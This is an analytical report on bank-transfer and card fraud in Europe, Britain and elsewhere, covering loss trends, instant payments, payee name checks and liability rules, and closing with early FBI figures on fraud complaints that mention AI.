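Dutch banks lost almost €10 million to online banking fraud in 2010 and €35 million in 2011, according to the Dutch Payments Association's *Payments remain secure despite rise in fraud* (2012). Criminals succeeded about 7,500 times in 2011, taking about €4,700 on average. The association pointed out that the 2011 loss was only 0.001% of the €3.2 trillion that passed through online banking. Large company payments hold that rate down, as they do for EU transfers, so the loss per user, about €3.20 across 11 million users, is more informative.

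Dutch losses from online banking fraud reached €24.8 million in the first half of 2012 and then fell to €10 million in the second half, according to Security Management's *Scherpe daling fraude internetbankieren* (2013). The annual totals don't show this drop because they were almost the same, at €35 million in 2011 and €34.8 million in 2012. Losses then fell to €9.6 million in 2013, €4.7 million in 2014 and €3.7 million in 2015. The Dutch Payments Association's *Online banking fraud now negligible* (2016) reports losses of €148,000 for the first half of 2016, more than 99% below the first half of 2012.

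Customers kept using online banking, which carried about 93% of transfers in both 2011 and 2013. The Dutch Payments Association's *Online banking fraud falls by more than half* (2013) still counted 11 million users, so the loss per user in 2013 was less than €0.90.

Several measures could have caused the fall. In April 2011 the banks, the national police and prosecutors set up the Electronic Crimes Taskforce, in which bank staff and detectives worked together. Banks also improved their detection software, shared warnings about money mules and made them repay the stolen money. Public campaigns told customers to keep their login codes secret.

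The timing suggests that the campaigns were not the main cause of the fall in losses. Dutch banks had run them since 2007, while losses were still rising. The best-known advert, which told people to hang up, click away and call their bank, first aired in autumn 2013, a year after losses had fallen sharply.

Losses fell most for malware, which suggests that banks' detection was responsible for the decline. The Dutch Payments Association's *Online banking fraud losses halved* reports that malware losses dropped by 90% in 2014, to under €500,000, while phishing losses fell from €4.7 million to €3.9 million. Better-informed customers should have made more difference to phishing, which depends on fooling them. Malware can make payments that the customer never sees but banks' software can spot.

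Arrests are another possible cause, since Russian police had caught some of the criminals in March 2012. But gangs were still making many attempts on Dutch accounts in 2013. British losses also rose by 43% between 2012 and 2014, which would be odd if arrests had removed the gangs behind this kind of theft. Dutch losses per inhabitant were more than twice the British level in 2011 but less than a fifth of it by 2014. Some gangs may have moved from Dutch banks to British ones, in which case the comparison overstates how much the Dutch defences achieved.

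Losses then rose from these low levels. Phishing losses nearly quadrupled in 2018, to €3.8 million, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. Criminals used stolen security codes to install the bank's app on their own phones and link it to the victim's account. The Dutch Payments Association's *Sharp rise in cybercrime causes higher losses* (2021) gives phishing losses of €12.8 million for 2020. Callers pretending to be from the bank, a type of fraud that had been rare a year earlier, took another €26.7 million. The combined €39.5 million was about the same as online banking losses in 2011, adjusted for inflation.

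### Testing the claim of an explosion

BCG's claim best fits the Dutch figures for 2010 to 2012, when losses grew about three and a half times in a single year. British losses grew fivefold between 2004 and 2009, but from a very low base.

Online banking remained a small part of British bank fraud throughout. *Payment Security* (Murdoch, 2014) gives combined annual totals for card, cheque and online banking fraud. Online banking made up about 5% of the total in 2005 and 11% in 2009, or perhaps 15% if the 2009 figure was understated as much as later ones were. The total rose from £503 million in 2005 to £704.3 million in 2008, and on the first-published figures online banking accounted for about 15% of that rise. The total fell to £529.6 million in 2009, while online banking losses were still growing, and to £410.6 million in 2011, by which time online banking losses were falling too. In 2008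 thieves took six times as much through remote card purchases as through online banking.

British losses from online banking fraud peaked in early 2009 and Dutch losses in early 2012, and banks in both countries cut them sharply within a year or two. British losses later rose to a higher peak during the pandemic, when criminals found it easier to deceive customers than to defeat the banks' software.

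BCG's claim also covers scams, but that part is harder to check because British banks began publishing losses from authorised fraud only in 2017, nearly twenty years after online banking arrived.

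## Separating speed from deception: instant payments and tricked payers

Bank transfers became faster in the same years that criminals shifted from breaking into accounts to deceiving their owners. Either change could raise transfer fraud, and each calls for a different defence. For example, a bank's one-day hold on a suspicious payment won't protect a customer who still believes the criminal's story a month later. One way to separate the effects of the two changes is to compare fraud on fast and slow transfers, then look at how fraud changed in places where transfer speeds stayed the same.

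### Why speed should help thieves

An ordinary euro transfer can take until the next working day to arrive, which gives the bank and the customer hours to spot a problem. An instant transfer has to arrive within ten seconds, so the bank's software must check it almost at once. Prima Pagina News' *Bonifici istantanei, Assoutenti* (2025) notes that once the money has arrived, the payer can't take it back without the recipient's consent.

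The recipient is often a money mule, who forwards the money to a second mule at another bank, and so on. Moving money through four accounts takes most of a week with next-day transfers but can take less than a minute with instant ones. The victim's bank then has to ask each bank along the chain to freeze money that has already left.

LUXHUB's *Insights from the latest EPC Fraud Trends Report (3)* (2026), from a payments technology company, makes the general claim that fraudsters thrive where money moves fast. But delay protects the victim only under one condition:

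time until someone notices < time until the money is out of reach

Suppose a thief breaks into an account at noon and the owner notices at six. The bank can still stop a next-day transfer, but not an instant one. A victim who discovers after eight months that an investment fund does not exist has lost the money either way. PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 43% of scam victims pay within an hour. A substantial share of scams, however, develop over weeks. If speed is the main problem, instant payments should increase losses most from account takeovers and callers who rush their victims, and least from slow confidence tricks.

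### Fast and slow transfers in the euro area

The EBA and ECB compared instant transfers with ordinary ones from the first half of 2022 to the second half of 2024.

| Instant euro transfers | All payments | Fraudulent payments | Change in fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | +74% | +59% | about −9% |
| Number | +98% | +175% | about +39% |

The last column comes from dividing the growth factors, for example 1.59 by 1.74. A euro sent by instant transfer was slightly less likely to reach a fraudster at the end of the period than at the start, but a given payment was considerably more likely to be fraudulent. The two rates moved in opposite directions because the average fraudulent payment shrank by 42%, from €2,299 to €1,332, while the average instant payment shrank by about 12%. The two institutions call the 42% decrease slight, which understates it.

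Criminals may have been stealing smaller sums from more people, or splitting each theft into more payments. Splitting would raise the number of fraudulent payments without adding victims. British banks count both cases and payments, and they recorded 1.6 payments per APP case in 2020 and 2.1 in 2025, so splitting probably explains some of the European increase.

Fraud on ordinary transfers rose by 33% in value and 31% in number over the same period. The EBA and ECB do not say how much ordinary transfers themselves grew, but instant transfers grew by 74% and went from slightly above 2% of the value of ordinary ones to 4%. Since that growth nearly doubled the share, ordinary transfers can hardly have grown at all, and their loss rate must have risen by roughly a third. One would expect the opposite if speed were driving the trend.

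The average fraudulent instant transfer was more than three-quarters as large as the average fraudulent ordinary transfer in early 2022, but less than half as large in the second half of 2024, when the ordinary one averaged €3,012. These ratios are a poor measure of criminals' success, because in these years companies mostly used ordinary transfers and private customers instant ones, so a thief who tricked an accounts department tended to receive a large, slow payment.

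The data also omit eight EU countries, including Poland and Sweden, and Italy's figures for both kinds of transfer are under revision because banks submitted incorrect data. Italy accounted for about 6% of all transfer fraud in the 2024 data, but its share of the much smaller instant total could be higher. A correction could easily erase the 9% fall in the loss rate by value, though it is less likely to erase the 39% rise by number.

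### France's sudden switch to instant transfers

In January 2025 French banks had to stop charging more for instant transfers than for ordinary ones. The number of instant transfers rose by 70% in the first half of the year, according to OSMP (2026), the French observatory for payment security, and their value rose by 118% over the whole year, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). This is close to a natural experiment, because a price change quickly moved a lot of money from slow to fast transfers.

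The loss rate on French instant transfers fell from 0.046% to 0.041%, but their value grew so much, from about €232 billion to €506 billion, that fraud on them nearly doubled, from about €108 million to €206 million. In 2025, instant transfers made up less than 2% of the value of all French transfers but about 42% of the fraud.

Fraud on slower transfers rose too, by some €32 million, and total transfer fraud rose 37% to €485 million. If customers and criminals had only switched from slower to instant transfers, fraud on the slower ones would have fallen by about as much as fraud on the instant ones rose. So the extra instant fraud was mostly new. Some of it may have moved from cards, since fraud on remote card payments fell by €46 million in the same year, about a third of the increase in transfer fraud.

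Speed may have attracted that new fraud, or fraudsters may have been getting better at manipulating people and used whichever type of transfer had become normal. The French data fit both explanations. OSMP describes criminals phishing for access to online banking and persuading customers to approve payments, and neither technique depends on how fast the money moves.

In 2025 the loss rate was 0.041% on instant transfers and 0.0020% on ordinary ones. This twentyfold gap is easier to explain, because large company payments again lower the rate on ordinary transfers. The channels companies use for bulk payments have a loss rate of only 0.0002%. Consumers also use cards, which rely on similar checks for online payments, and OSMP finds that cards have a slightly higher loss rate than instant transfers.

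### Brazil, India and the United States

Over 100 jurisdictions now have fast payment systems, according to *Faster digital payments* (2024), a Bank for International Settlements volume. The fraud figures that their operators and regulators publish are not comparable, although they appear to be.

| Service | Period | Fraud, share of value | Fraud, share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, instant transfers | 2025 | 0.041% | – |
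| Italy, instant transfers | second half of 2025 | 0.028% | 0.012% |
| Brazil, Pix | 2024 | about 0.019% | – |
| India, UPI | year to March 2024 | about 0.005% | about 0.001% |
| United States, Zelle | 2023 | – | about 0.05% |

The Brazilian rate is the roughly R$4.9 billion of fraud in the central bank's data divided by the value of all Pix payments, and it depends on victims complaining to their bank. India's finance ministry told parliament that fraud on UPI, the country's mobile payment system, came to ₹10.9 billion, based on what banks and payment companies report to the central bank. Zelle's operator, a company owned by large American banks, says that customers reported no fraud or scam on 99.95% of payments.

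A Zelle payment therefore looks about fifty times as likely to be fraudulent as a UPI payment. But Indians use UPI to buy tea and vegetables by scanning a code at the stall. The average UPI payment is about ₹1,500, or $18. Americans use Zelle mostly to send money to other people. A customer's complaint is also easier to register than a fraud that a bank must classify and report. The French count leaves out investment scams, romance scams and fake online sales.

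Changes within one country are more informative. By the same calculation, the loss rate rose by about a tenth on Pix between 2023 and 2024 and by about a third on UPI in the year to March 2024, although neither system became faster in that time.

### Britain: constant speed, diverging losses

Britain's Faster Payments service has moved money within seconds since 2008, so payment speed doesn't explain changes in losses since then. Losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud were £420.7 million in 2020, £583.2 million in 2021, £459.7 million in 2023 and £576.4 million in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 figure is about a fifth below the 2021 peak, which was about £720 million in 2025 prices, and only slightly above the 2020 figure.

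UK Finance sorts these losses into eight kinds of scam, in two groups. In what it calls malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a genuine person or organisation but the money goes to someone else. In malicious payee fraud, the victim pays the intended recipient, who is a fraudster.

| Scam | What the victim believes | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate | A supplier or solicitor has a new bank account | £68.8m | £56.7m | £50.3m | £41.3m |
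| CEO | The boss needs an urgent payment | £4.8m | £12.7m | £11.6m | £5.6m |
| Police or bank impersonation | Savings must move to a "safe account" | £90.9m | £137.3m | £78.9m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | A tax office or utility is owed money | £55.8m | £77.5m | £57.3m | £36.9m |
| All redirection | | £220.3m | £284.2m | £198.1m | £139.3m |
| Purchase | A seller will deliver the goods | £51.1m | £64.1m | £85.9m | £118.1m |
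| Investment | A fund will pay a high return | £109.4m | £171.7m | £107.8m | £221.5m |
| Romance | A partner met online needs help | £17.8m | £30.9m | £36.5m | £39.2m |
| Advance fee | A fee will release a larger sum | £22.2m | £32.1m | £31.3m | £58.4m |
| All malicious payee | | £200.5m | £298.8m | £261.5m | £437.2m |

UK Finance's table for "other impersonation" mistakenly lists the same figures for personal-account losses and refunds from 2020 to 2023. Someone seems to have pasted one row over the other. The totals used here look sound, because the eight types add up to the published APP total in every year.

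Redirection scams fell from 52% of losses in 2020 to 24% in 2025, while all four types of malicious payee scam reached record levels. Unauthorised fraud through online, mobile and telephone banking almost halved over the same years, from £197.3 million to £104.4 million. Speed cannot explain why malicious payee scams more than doubled while the other two kinds of fraud shrank, because thieves could move stolen money just as quickly in all three cases.

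Data on slower payment types support the same conclusion. About 80% of APP losses in 2025 went through Faster Payments, either because scammers prefer the service or because their victims use it for most payments. But losses on Faster Payments rose by 32% between 2020 and 2025, while losses on international transfers, which are generally slower, tripled from £22.7 million to £69.6 million.

Fraud rates also differ widely among open banking payments, even though these move at much the same speed. Open banking lets an outside company start a payment from a customer's bank account, and most of these payments travel over Faster Payments. *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) found fraud on 0.024% of consumers' payments in the first quarter of 2026, eight times the 0.003% rate for businesses. The rate was 0.026% for one-off payments, about four times the 0.007% rate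 for recurring ones. The overall share of payments that were fraudulent had doubled in a year, from 0.012% to 0.024%.

The British series rules out speed as the reason for the changes since 2020, but it doesn't prove that speed is harmless. Losses might have been lower throughout if British transfers still took three days, and nobody can check, because there are no APP figures from before the service opened.

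### How a payee name check works

Banks long ignored the name on a transfer. A customer could type "Harris & Co Solicitors" next to a criminal's account number, and the criminal would receive the money. Britain's largest banks began checking names in 2020 through a service called Confirmation of Payee, and other banks followed. The EU's version, Verification of Payee, became compulsory for most euro-area banks on 9 October 2025, for ordinary transfers as well as instant ones.

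The check runs before the customer confirms the payment. The payer's bank sends the typed name and account number to the payee's bank, which compares the name with the one on the account and replies that it matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. The payer sees the answer and decides whether to pay. The check takes a second or two, so it doesn't depend on slowing the payment down.

The weakness is false alarms, because people type nicknames and businesses trade under names that differ from those on their accounts. If 1% of genuine transfers produced a warning, then at the Italian rate of 12 frauds per 100,000 instant transfers, a bank would show about 1,000 mistaken warnings for at most 12 correct ones. Customers who see that many mistaken warnings learn to click past them.

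Name checks also stop at the border. PYMNTS's *Europe's Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) describes them as systems that each country builds for itself, and American plans as unfinished. International payments therefore often go unchecked, which may be one reason British APP losses on them have grown so fast.

### What the introduction of name checks did

Italy seems to offer the best result so far. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Payments* (2026) reports that, according to the Bank of Italy, fraud took €28 of every €100,000 sent by instant transfer in the second half of 2025, 38% less than in the first half and 53% less than a year earlier. The Bank of Italy credits better prevention and public warnings after the EU's instant payment rules, which include the name check, took effect.

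If both percentages refer to the rate by value, the rate was about €60 a year earlier and €45 in the first half of 2025, so nearly half of the fall came before name checks were compulsory. The checks applied for only 12 of the 26 weeks in the second half. If payments were spread evenly over the period, the checks could have caused the rest of the fall alone only by stopping more than four-fifths of instant-transfer fraud in those 12 weeks. That is not believable for a tool that works only on redirected payments. Part of the fall probably came from a larger denominator, as in France, because more everyday payments became instant once they cost no extra. Banks' other defences may account for the remainder.

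In France, OSMP (2025) expected name checks to reduce the risk that criminals substitute their own account number for the real one. The annual figures for 2025 can't show whether the checks did so, because they ran for less than a quarter of the year.

Britain has the longest record, but it begins after instant payments were introduced. Name checks are best suited to invoice and mandate fraud, because the payer usually knows the genuine payee's name and types it in. Losses from this fraud fell by 18% in 2021, the first full year of name checks at the large banks, while losses from police and bank impersonation rose by 51% and losses from the other two redirection scams also rose. This difference would be expected if the checks worked against invoice and mandate fraud. They are easier to get around in impersonation scams, where a caller posing as the bank can tell the victim to expect a mismatch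 and continue with the payment.

After 2021 the contrast disappears. Police and bank impersonation fell by 60% between 2021 and 2025, faster than invoice fraud. UK Finance credits advertising campaigns and warnings shown while the customer is making the payment. The end of lockdowns, which had kept people at home to answer calls, is another possible cause. Without figures for the APP fraud that banks stop, it isn't possible to tell whether criminals made fewer attempts or failed more often.

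### Why checks and warnings miss the other half

A name check tests whether an account belongs to the person or firm the payer has named. In redirection fraud, a homebuyer might enter their solicitor's name for an account that belongs to a stranger, and the bank can detect the mismatch. In malicious payee fraud, the account does belong to the named payee, who is lying about what they will do with the money. An investor who sends £5,000 to "Northgate Capital Ltd" gets a match because the account belongs to a company with that name. No bank record exposes the company's lie on the day of the payment, and the match may even reassure the victim.

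Warnings fail for a related reason. A warning that banks never ask customers to move money to a safe account contradicts the caller, but a warning that investments can be fraudulent contradicts nothing specific the victim has been told. UK Finance notes that people who believe in the payee are likely to pay anyway.

Detection software has trouble too, because the payments look normal. Purchase scams cost £671 on average, an ordinary price for a phone. Romance scams involve an average of 9.7 payments, often starting small, so by the time the sums grow, the customer has already paid the recipient many times. Some scams fall between the two groups. Italian parents have been receiving texts from someone posing as their child, who claims to have lost a phone and to need urgent help. If the text asks them to pay a named third person, the name check will find a match.

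Criminals may also have moved from redirection to malicious payee scams as redirection became harder, but this could explain only about a third of the recent rise in malicious payee losses. Those losses rose by £176 million after 2023, three times the further fall in redirection losses. Over the whole period since 2021, the two changes almost match, with redirection losses down £145 million and malicious payee losses up £138 million, but both fell between 2021 and 2023. The two types of scam also take different skills, since impersonating a bank takes a persuasive caller, whereas fake investments and goods are often sold through social media adverts. Where UK Finance knows how the scam began, the share of losses from scams that started by phone or text fell from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025.

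UK Finance records a loss when the bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams may take years to accept what happened. Some of the £437 million recorded for 2025 therefore left victims' accounts in earlier years, which also makes it harder to link the rise to AI or to the refund rules that began in October 2024.

### Manipulation in the EU figures

EU data are not split by scam type, but manipulation of the payer as a whole rose from 65% of the value of transfer fraud in 2023 to 74% in 2024, and from 55% to 71% of the number of fraudulent transfers. Total transfer fraud was about €2.03 billion in 2023 and €2.52 billion in 2024, so manipulation came to about €1.32 billion and €1.86 billion. All other transfer fraud fell by about 8%, to €0.65 billion, so manipulation accounts for the entire increase. EBA (2025) similarly concludes that strong customer authentication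 still works against the fraud it was designed for, while manipulation needs new defences.

Name checks can stop only the redirected payments in that €1.86 billion. If the EU's mix in 2024 resembled Britain's in 2020, when large British banks were just introducing the checks, about half was redirection, or nearly €1 billion. If it resembled Britain's mix in 2025, redirection made up about €450 million. Even a check that stopped every redirected payment would then leave between €0.9 billion and €1.4 billion of fraud a year.

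## Finding who had reason to defend: liability, reimbursement and delay

A payee name check is simple technology, yet Britain's largest banks didn't offer one until twelve years after customers could send money within seconds, and euro-area customers waited eight years after instant transfers began. American shops were still swiping magnetic stripes two decades after every French bank had issued chip cards. Engineering difficulty doesn't explain such long delays. Economists usually suggest that the people able to fix the problem weren't bearing the losses.

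### The argument from incentives

Ross Anderson made this argument in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), using the example of cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof generally fell on the customer, and banks there grew careless until waves of fraud forced them to act. American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud. Anderson's explanation was that they spent the money more effectively.

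Suppose a defence costs C a year and prevents losses of P. It is worth having if P is greater than C. But a bank that bears only a share q of the losses will pay for it only if

q × P > C

A check that costs £40 million and prevents £100 million of fraud is worthwhile overall. But a bank that bears 30% of the losses would save only £30 million by installing it, so it has no financial reason to do so. A bank that bears 50% would save £50 million, which is more than the check costs.

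The formula leaves out reputation and pressure from regulators, which can lead a bank to act even when q is close to zero. It also assumes that one party can install the defence alone. Payment defences often require two or more parties to act, and the one that bears the loss may not be the one that has to buy the equipment.

### The American liability shift

Before October 2015, card issuers paid for most counterfeit fraud in American shops, but the shops had to buy the chip terminals, so a shop that bought one was saving the issuer money. The card networks changed this by making the shop pay if the card had a chip and the shop couldn't read it. The issuer still paid if both sides had adopted chips, or neither had. The share of in-person purchases on credit and ordinary debit cards made with chips rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

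Losses also moved to shops. Hayashi and colleagues found that shops' losses on signature purchases, as a share of sales, rose sixfold between an earlier year and the year after the liability shift. Shops lost more than 9 basis points on swiped purchases and about 0.02 basis points on chip purchases. Total fraud on swiped purchases had not risen, so shops were mainly paying for fraud that issuers used to cover.

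At those rates, a shop with $10 million of swiped sales would lose about $9,000 a year, compared with $20 if every customer used a chip. A corner shop with $200,000 of swiped sales would lose only $180, which may not cover the price of a new terminal. Small shops therefore had much less incentive to upgrade.

Incentives explain only part of the delay. The networks announced the shift in 2011 and 2012, without any government mandate, and then ran into coordination problems. American debit cards must work on at least two unaffiliated networks, but Visa and Mastercard held rights to the chip technology and began reaching agreements with the domestic debit networks only in February 2014. Some shops bought terminals in time but remained liable while they waited for certification. Fraud chargebacks rose after 2015 even at petrol stations, which were exempt until October 2020, probably because criminals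 were exploiting the magnetic stripe while they still could.

The rule also encouraged the use of chips more than PINs. Mastercard, American Express and Discover moved the cost of lost-or-stolen fraud onto the side with weaker security, but Visa did not, so a shop gained no protection on Visa cards by asking for a PIN. That may be one reason lost-or-stolen fraud grew so much on the debit networks that rarely require a PIN. By 2021, shops were losing 7.9 basis points of in-person spending on those networks, issuers 4.3 and cardholders 2.5, according to Hayashi. Cardholders' losses jumped that year, although neither the law nor the networks' rules on cardholder liability had changed.

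### Who pays for fraud on European transfers

European customers bear a much larger share of fraud losses on bank transfers than on card payments. In the EBA and ECB data for 2024, customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost on transfers and 38% of the €1.3 billion lost on cards. The customer's own bank or card issuer bore about 13% of transfer losses and a third of card losses. A bank therefore has to prevent about €7.70 of transfer fraud to save itself €1, while a card issuer has to prevent about €3 of card fraud.

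Most transfer fraud involves manipulating the customer (74% in 2024), and banks often hold customers responsible for payments they approved. If customers bore all the losses from manipulation, they must also have borne about two-fifths of the losses from other transfer fraud, where a criminal made the payment, assuming that banks recovered similar shares of both. The EBA and ECB suspect that some banks count any payment that passed strong customer authentication as authorised. If so, authentication makes theft harder but also weakens the customer's claim to a refund when a theft succeeds.

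The split of fraud losses between banks and customers varies widely across countries under the same European law. Banks in Austria bore about 40% of transfer losses, while customers in most countries bore over 80%. Card issuers in Ireland bore 85% of card losses, while customers in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania bore more than 70%.

These figures fit the incentive argument but don't test it. The published shares are too unreliable to show whether fraud falls faster where banks bear more of the cost, since a few cases can swing them in a small country. A low fraud rate could instead explain weak defences on transfers. The rate is about a thirtieth of that on cards, so a bank might see little to gain from new checks even if it bore every loss.

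### Britain makes banks repay

Britain offers a better test because liability changed on a known date. From 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms had to refund most people tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Some large banks already refunded many victims under a voluntary code, but the receiving bank, which is best placed to notice a money mule's account, previously had little financial reason to look for one.

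Estimates of how much victims get back vary with what is counted:

| Measure | Share repaid |
|---|---|
| Losses eligible under the rule, first year | 88% |
| All domestic consumer losses, before the rule | 54% |
| All domestic consumer losses, after the rule | 65% |
| All APP losses, including businesses and foreign transfers, 2025 | 61% |
| All APP losses, first half of 2026 | 65% |

The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* reports that victims got back 88% of eligible losses. If the £173 million was that 88%, eligible losses came to about £197 million, roughly a third of the £576.4 million that banks recorded for all APP fraud in 2025. The rest included foreign transfers, business losses, payments to the victim's own cryptocurrency account, and scams that took place before the rule began.

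The evidence so far is against critics' warnings that guaranteed refunds would make people careless. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not taken enough care, though some banks say this exception is hard to use. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), just 24% of recent victims had even heard of the refund rule, and about half of the victims who had gone without a refund had never asked for one.

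### Why recorded losses rose anyway

APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, the first full year of the rule. In the first half of 2026 they were £316 million, 22% higher than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Unauthorised fraud, which banks almost always refund, fell by 2% over the same six months. The rule seems to have failed, judging by these figures.

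Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, reached the opposite conclusion. It estimates that the value of scams sent through Faster Payments was 21% lower after the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent.

UK Finance dates a loss to when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it to when the victim paid. If someone sent money to a fake investment fund in March 2023, realised in September 2024 and received a decision in February 2025, UK Finance would count the loss in 2025. A claims company with 594 investment cases found that victims took up to 18 months on average to report the fraud.

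Late discovery explains at most part of the 2025 rise. Total APP losses grew by about £92 million, including £63 million from investment scams and about £20 million from purchase scams. Victims of purchase scams don't take 18 months to notice that their goods haven't arrived.

The explanation also becomes less convincing over time. If investment scams take about 18 months to report, many of the claims that banks closed in the first half of 2026 came from scams that happened around or after the start of the rule. Yet investment losses were £126.3 million in that half-year, compared with £221.5 million in all of 2025.

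Frontier Economics has the opposite problem. To compare periods fairly, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months, which excludes most of the slow ones. It suggests that the true fall could be £91 million a year if slow scams fell as much as fast ones, but that assumption now looks doubtful. The safest reading is that scams that victims discover quickly did fall when the rule took effect, and that nobody yet knows what happened to the slow ones.

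### How much of the fall the rule caused

Every British bank came under the rule at once, so there is no untreated group for comparison. Frontier Economics instead checked whether fraud fell most where the rule changed incentives most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all.

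Some of this would have happened without the rule. Firms with extreme figures in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next, and firms with poor controls have the most room to improve. But the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their size, as the best, a gap too large to be mostly luck.

A second rival explanation is the name check, which spread to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024. Frontier Economics gives this little weight because the largest banks, which handle about 90% of transfers, had used the check since 2020. But scammers may have preferred the remaining firms, and these may overlap with the firms whose fraud fell most.

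Interviews suggest that liability played a role. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code said its chief executive ordered a review because of the new liability, which led to new detection models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. Firms that were already refunding victims described smaller changes, mostly to their checks on receiving accounts. The incentive argument predicts this, since their liability had changed for the payments they received. But the firms' regulator had hired the evaluator who interviewed them, so they may have had reason to present themselves as responsive.

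Banks were refunding 54% of losses before the rule, so preventing £73 million of fraud would have saved them about £39 million. Frontier Economics puts the extra cost of prevention at £31–41 million a year, so the decision was close. At the new refund rate of 65%, the saving rises to about £47 million, more than the cost. These are industry averages. A bank that had refunded almost nobody had far less reason than the average bank to act before the rule, so the rule increased its incentive by much more.

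Some of the fraud probably moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on APP payments sent abroad rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and the consumer group Which? also points to sharp growth in transfers within the same bank. If the rule caused all of the growth abroad, it would cancel more than half of the £73 million fall. On that assumption, Frontier Economics puts the net benefit of the policy at between −£4 million and £8 million a year, even counting the assumed fall in slow scams. It considers this too pessimistic because fraud might have grown without the rule, partly through AI, but it can't say by how much.

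### The firms that carry the scam to the victim

Banks see only the end of a scam, when the customer may want to make the payment. The adverts, fake profiles and phone calls reach the customer through other companies, which bear almost none of the loss. In the first half of 2026, 58% of British APP cases started on online platforms and 16% on telephone networks, and each group accounted for a third of losses.

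If the incentive argument is right, those companies will underinvest in stopping scams. UK Finance reports that a trial of sharing banks' intelligence with a major platform raised detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%, which suggests that cheap defences were available and unused. The banks want platforms to share the cost, so they had an interest in the trial succeeding. UK Finance doesn't name the platform or report how many genuine adverts the screening blocked.

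Australia and Singapore have both tried to bring these companies into a national programme, with different results.

Australia opened its National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023 to share reports among banks, telecoms firms, platforms and police. The centre's combined loss figures fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. The 2024 fall was 26%, while British APP losses rose by 5% that year. That gap is the best evidence for the programme, but it probably overstates the effect, because losses were already falling in 2023, when the centre existed for only half the year. Large Australian banks also began blocking or delaying some payments to cryptocurrency exchanges around the same time. The centre might explain most of the 2024 fall or only a small part of it.

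Australia's scam losses fell before anyone became liable for them, which a simple version of the incentive argument does not explain. The country's four largest banks had been repaying only 2–5% of scam losses, according to a 2023 review by the securities regulator, and a law imposing duties and fines on banks, telecoms firms and platforms passed only in February 2025. Political pressure and the threat of that law may have prompted firms to act, as liability did in Britain.

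Singapore started earlier. Its police set up an Anti-Scam Centre in 2019, and since 2023 organisations have had to register the sender names they use for texts. Losses were still S$661 million in 2022 and S$652 million in 2023, then jumped to S$1.1 billion in 2024. One victim lost about S$125 million in cryptocurrency, but the total would have risen by about half even without that case.

In December 2024 Singapore introduced a framework that makes banks, and then telecoms firms, pay for phishing losses if they neglected set duties. Scam losses in the first half of 2025 were S$456 million, 13% lower than a year earlier. The framework can explain little of that fall, because it covers phishing that leads to unauthorised payments, and most Singaporean victims made the payment themselves. Singapore's experience suggests coordination doesn't reliably hold losses down, although losses might have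 risen faster without it.

### How long each defence took

The table dates each threat from its first clear sign, such as a documented wave of fraud, the launch of the payment system or the first published losses. It dates each defence from when it covered most payments or the largest banks were using it.

| Threat | First clear sign | Widespread defence | Delay | Who bore most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
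| Copied stripes, Britain | Early 1990s | Chip and PIN, 2006 | About 14 years | Card issuers |
| Copied stripes, United States | Early 1990s | Chips, 2022 | About 30 years | Issuers, then shops without chip terminals |
| Stolen card numbers online, Britain | 2000 | Two proofs of identity, 2022 | 22 years | Mainly shops |
| Break-ins to online accounts, Britain | 2004 | Code readers and detection, 2011 | 7 years | Banks |
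| Break-ins to online accounts, Netherlands | 2007 | Detection software, 2012 | 5 years | Banks |
| Redirected transfers, Britain | 2008 | Name checks, 2020 | 12 years | Victims |
| Redirected transfers, euro area | 2017 | Name checks, 2025 | 8 years | Victims |
| Fake sellers and funds, Britain | 2017 | None yet | 9 years so far | Victims until refunds spread |

Defences came fastest against break-ins to online accounts, where banks bore most of the loss and could install the defences themselves. Card defences took longest. Issuers and shops bore the losses from card fraud, but neither could solve the problem alone. Issuers needed shops to buy terminals, and online shops, which usually pay for remote fraud, needed issuers to check the customer. Online shops also feared that an extra step at the checkout would lose them more in sales than it saved in fraud.

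Technology may explain part of this pattern, because a bank can update its detection software in weeks, while replacing millions of terminals takes years, whoever pays. But the United States took about twice as long as Britain to replace the same kind of terminal, so equipment alone can't explain its delay.

The starting dates are also debatable. Counting British redirection fraud from 2017, when banks first published APP losses, would cut the delay from twelve years to three. But earlier figures may be missing because customers, rather than banks, bore the losses. British banks published their own card losses from 1991 but didn't publish customers' losses to deception until 2017.

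## Looking for AI in the loss figures since 2023

Generative AI can write a fake fund's sales pitch, keep up a romance by text and copy a relative's voice. It should therefore help most with scams that deceive the payer, the kind banks are worst at stopping. If criminals have gained from it, losses to these scams should have grown faster since 2023 than they would have without it. Testing this requires either a count of frauds that involved AI or a way to separate AI's effect from growth that was already under way.

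### The FBI's first count

Victims reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud committed through the internet or other technology accounted for $17.7 billion of that, up about 29%.

For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. It found 22,364, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893.3 million, or 4.3% of all losses.

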